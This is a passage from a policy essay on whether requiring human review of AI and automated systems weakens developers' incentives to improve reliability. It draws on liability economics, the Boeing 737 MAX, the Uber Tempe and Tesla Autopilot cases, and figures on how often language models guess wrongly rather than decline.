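Careful hospitals could similarly end up paying for careless ones. However, Hay and Spier assume that a manufacturer cannot observe how careful its customers are, whereas an AI developer often can. The developer could charge more to a hospital whose radiologists routinely sign drafts without opening the images, or stop supplying that hospital.

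Nguyen and colleagues propose that the United States similarly hold anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted some of the AI's blame to a user who cannot pay. When the researchers explained such rules to participants and showed them the financial consequences, few changed their division of fault enough to alter who owed what. This is some evidence that real jurors would not adjust their findings to defeat the rule.

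Europe's Product Liability Directive already makes the developer of a defective tool pay the patient in full. This protects the patient, but its effect on the developer's spending depends on how much the developer later recovers from the hospital. If national law lets the developer recover two-thirds, it bears a third of the loss and has no more reason to make the $10 million improvement than if damages were divided from the start.

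Regulators can also set a minimum standard instead of relying on damages. In Tsoy's model, a well-enforced minimum never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one can drive the supplier out of the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes that developers who join a system of private oversight receive protection from tort claims over users' misuse. This could be a full safe harbour or a presumption of reasonable care that the plaintiff could try to rebut. Both approaches focus on what the developer did, so neither excuses it merely because a reviewer was careless.

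Disclosure would address the secrecy directly, and it is the best economic argument for the RISE Act. If published test results let hospitals compare how many small bleeds each tool misses, they could pay more for the better one, and an immune developer would still have a reason to improve. But this works only if the professionals who use the tool also expect to pay for the harm. In the earlier example, a statute limits the radiologist to $2 million of a $9 million loss, so the radiologist's side bears only two-ninths of it. If the same proportion applied to every uncaught error, an improvement that spared patients $15 million of harm would save the buyers only about $3.3 million, and they would not pay $10 million for it.

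## What the record shows about makers who relied on human backup

Economic models predict that developers will spend less on reliability when somebody else pays for the errors that reviewers miss. Real developers may or may not behave that way, and outsiders can't easily see their motives. A company might leave a known weakness in its product because it expects reviewers to catch the errors, or because it expects them to take the legal blame. Liability rules directly affect only the second motive.

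Morris, Maddalon and Miner of NASA, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, call the second motive "moral hazard", the tendency to take more risk when another party bears the consequences. They describe their argument as speculative and draw their examples from insurance and banking.

Accident investigations offer better evidence, because officials can often obtain internal documents that a company would never publish. But in the United States, federal law bars an injured person from using a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, as evidence in a suit for damages, so the person's lawyers have to prove the same facts again.

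### Blame is not the same as design effort

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human supervisor of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had little control over it, instead of the technology, so its reputation is not damaged.

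One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room did not directly display the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. The presidential commission that investigated still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

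Elish comes closest to making a claim about design when discussing Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A maker can meet such a rule without finding out whether startled pilots can use that time. However, Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on that model, though not yet on this aircraft.

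Elish says the article concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the 1980s, this radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such oversight. Green finds that most research suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies therefore give officials false confidence in flawed tools and shift blame from vendors and agency leaders to front-line staff.

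In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the way the police had investigated. The police chief also blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. (The city paid the man $300,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit.)

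This is good evidence that vendors and agencies use reviewers to deflect blame, but it isn't evidence that vendors put less effort into accuracy. Green studied policies and the people who use algorithms, not vendors' budgets or engineering decisions. Green's argument about false confidence also doesn't depend on vendors' effort. If a review requirement persuades an agency to buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected, more people suffer from the tool's errors, even if the vendor would have built the same tool without the requirement.

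Green's remedy would still affect vendors. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm is trustworthy and that people can oversee it, and win public approval. A vendor could no longer sell a poor tool by promising human review.

### Boeing's four seconds

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On both flights that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots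 tried to raise it.

Aircraft makers grade each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the grade determines how strict the safety requirements are. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. That assumption directly lowered the safety standard MCAS had to meet. Federal Aviation Administration rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so the highest grade would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

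Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but Boeing simulated only the movement of the tail surface that pushes the nose down, not a failed sensor. On the real flights, the failed sensor also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots who died had a harder task than the pilots in the simulator.

Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", whereas federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, according to a summary by the House Transportation Committee (2020). "The reaction time was long," one employee wrote to another that November, in an email quoted by Fortune (2020). CBS News reports that the test result appeared in six internal reports over several years, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers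 about it. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing changed neither the design nor the training in response to the test.

In Boeing's defence, its assumptions about how pilots would respond followed FAA guidance, and pilots could overcome the fault. The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do. But the other two crews that faced the failure crashed, which is a poor record for a safeguard that so much depended on.

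In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. It also accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each event, and never to push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter by pulling back. Airlines also had to train pilots in a simulator.

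This history supports the first motive much more than the second. Boeing counted on pilots to catch the error, but it was fully exposed to lawsuits when it made that decision and could hardly have expected the pilots' role to protect it from claims by victims' families. The House investigators also blame production pressure, which would have existed under any liability rule. If anything, the case suggests that the threat of liability does little good when a company has convinced itself that the accident won't happen.

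### Uber's safety driver

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how much Uber's design left to her.

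The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her, for example as a vehicle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it did not warn the driver when that second began. Uber had also chosen not to let it brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. Uber had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

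Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked, because it trained its operators to look out for them. It also knew that operators broke the rules, because it had caught 18 of them using their phones in less than a year, even though supervisors seldom checked the in-car video. In autumn 2017 it still cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).

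Vasquez, Uber's operator, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes.

The consequences fit Elish's account of blame, at least in criminal law. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

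When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars had two operators again, and a chime sounded if a camera detected the driver looking away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the system brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. It programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it kept Volvo's automatic braking on after changing the frequency of its own radars. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

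Uber made these changes within nine months, so it could probably have made at least some of them earlier. That is a reason to think the safety driver's presence had made them seem less urgent. But Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. False alarms are less dangerous at that speed than at the 45 miles per hour it had allowed in Tempe, so its experience on the loop doesn't show that removing the delay would have been safe before the crash.

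Liability is again a weak explanation. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, so Uber could not escape the claim of Herzberg's family by blaming Vasquez. Uber relied on her even though it was legally responsible for her mistakes. Without a safety driver, Uber would probably have kept the car off public roads for longer rather than built a better one by March 2018. Human backup may therefore do more to speed up the release of unreliable systems than to reduce the work companies put into them.

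### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla has more to gain from a liability shield than Boeing or Uber had, because the person supervising Autopilot is usually a customer with separate legal responsibility. Tesla has stressed that responsibility since it released its automatic steering in 2015, when, Elish recounts, Elon Musk warned that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility".

Tesla soon learned that drivers did not always pay attention. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Tesla's cars inferred attention mainly from pressure on the steering wheel. After the first crash, which killed the driver, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention.

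Tesla tightened its monitoring in stages. In September 2016, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating the Williston crash, Tesla began locking drivers out of automatic steering if they ignored repeated warnings. These lockouts are the "strikeouts" that George McGee kept evading before the Key Largo crash. In 2021 Tesla started watching drivers with a camera inside the car. In December 2023, after a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. Four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was good enough, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

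The August 2025 verdict in *Benavides* came too late to have caused any of these changes. Earlier lawsuits, or the fear of them, may have contributed, but given the timing, regulators seem the more likely cause. Drivers, passengers and bystanders suffered most of the harm in the meantime, although Tesla also settled some claims.

Tesla's 2023 recall addressed the driver's attention rather than the car's ability to avoid obstacles. That can be a sensible priority, because a driver who watches the road can catch many kinds of error. Developers can work on both the reviewer's alertness and the machine's accuracy, and a review requirement may shift money from either one to the other. Tesla had a strong commercial reason to keep improving its driving software throughout, since it hoped to sell cars that needed no supervision.

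### Improvements that no lawsuit forced

Some developers have responded to unreliable supervisors by relying on them less. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car project gave up on a car that would hand control to a human in the hardest situations because it decided it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. Google faced the same law as Uber but reached the opposite conclusion, and aimed for a car that would not need a human driver.

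Volvo fitted automatic braking as standard on the car that Uber adapted, although federal safety standards did not require it and the driver was legally responsible for braking. The European safety organisation Euro NCAP tests such systems and publishes the results, so buyers can compare them. Daimler Truck sold comparable technology as an optional extra on the truck in *Ortiz*. Both companies could have argued that an attentive driver didn't need the system, so being able to make that argument doesn't explain why only Volvo made it standard.

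Public testing may also have helped facial recognition. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software failed to find a matching photograph in 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. Vendors made this improvement while police forces routinely described matches as leads for an officer to check. However, the tests used fairly good photographs, and the institute later found that many systems made more false matches for some racial groups than for others.

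A few companies have gone further and accepted liability voluntarily. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, though it did not yet sell such a car. Digital Diagnostics, whose AI detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the system's diagnoses. These promises show that customers value a developer's willingness to pay. But both apply when no human checks the output, so they are weak evidence of what liability a developer will accept when a reviewer could have caught the error.

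All of these companies also faced some liability. Volvo and Google could expect lawsuits if their cars hurt people, and may have improved their designs partly to avoid them. The examples refute the strongest form of the worry, that developers never improve a product when a human is responsible for catching its errors, but they can't show how much more the developers would have done under a stricter rule.

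### Models that guess and models that decline

Language models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts this share at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

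A gap between 4 and 59 per cent among leading models is too wide to blame on the limits of the technology. Developers can train a model to decline more of the questions it can't answer, so this reliability is partly a design choice. There is a trade-off, since a model that declined every question would score zero but be useless. A lower score also doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers. A model that can't correctly answer 10 questions out of 100 and guesses on half of those gives 5 wrong answers, while one that can't correctly answer 60 and guesses on 11 per cent of those gives between 6 and 7.

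The spread in these figures doesn't show whether liability matters. The companies sell to many of the same customers under broadly the same laws, so different liability rules can't explain why their models differ. But all of the figures might be lower if developers had to pay for every wrong answer that a reviewer missed.

### A comparison that could settle it

The record is biased toward disasters because investigators read a company's emails after its human backup has failed. It contains few cases in which a company relied on people and they coped. Commercial aviation became much safer while pilots remained legally responsible for highly automated aircraft, but safe landings don't lead to inquiries. After a crash, a company also faces bad publicity, regulators and lawsuits at once, and any of these could explain why it redesigns its product.

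To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare developers who face the same review requirement but different rules about uncaught errors. Suppose that scan tools in two states each make dangerous errors on 1 per cent of scans. One state then gives developers immunity whenever a radiologist has to check the output, and the other changes nothing. Two years later, the error rate is 0.9 per cent in the state with immunity and 0.7 per cent in the other. The difference of 0.2 percentage points would be a fair estimate of the effect of immunity, provided that the two error rates would otherwise have fallen by the same amount.

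Researchers could easily measure each tool's own errors separately from the catch rate by running old and new versions on the same scans with no radiologist involved. But a developer usually sells one version everywhere, so a rule in one state affects patients in all of them. A study would have to compare developers that sell mainly under one rule with developers that sell mainly under another. Europe's new Product Liability Directive allows such a comparison, since it makes developers fully liable for defective software even if a reviewer also makes a mistake. However, the EU is also phasing in its AI Act, which would make the effect of liability harder to isolate.

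A different comparison would test whether the presence of a reviewer by itself makes developers complacent. Liability would have to stay the same while the amount of review changed, as might happen in a pilot like Utah's that withdraws physicians in stages. If a developer's system improved markedly just before each withdrawal, that would suggest the developer had been relying on the physicians until then.

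Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally spent more on product research, except where those costs were very high. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that after states limited the liability of doctors and other health care providers, inventors there patented fewer medical devices. This may be because doctors who expect to pay for mistakes are keener to buy equipment that prevents them. Research spending and patents don't measure error rates, so neither study settles the question for a scan tool. But the second result runs against the simple worry that developers do less to prevent errors when the professionals using their products are liable.
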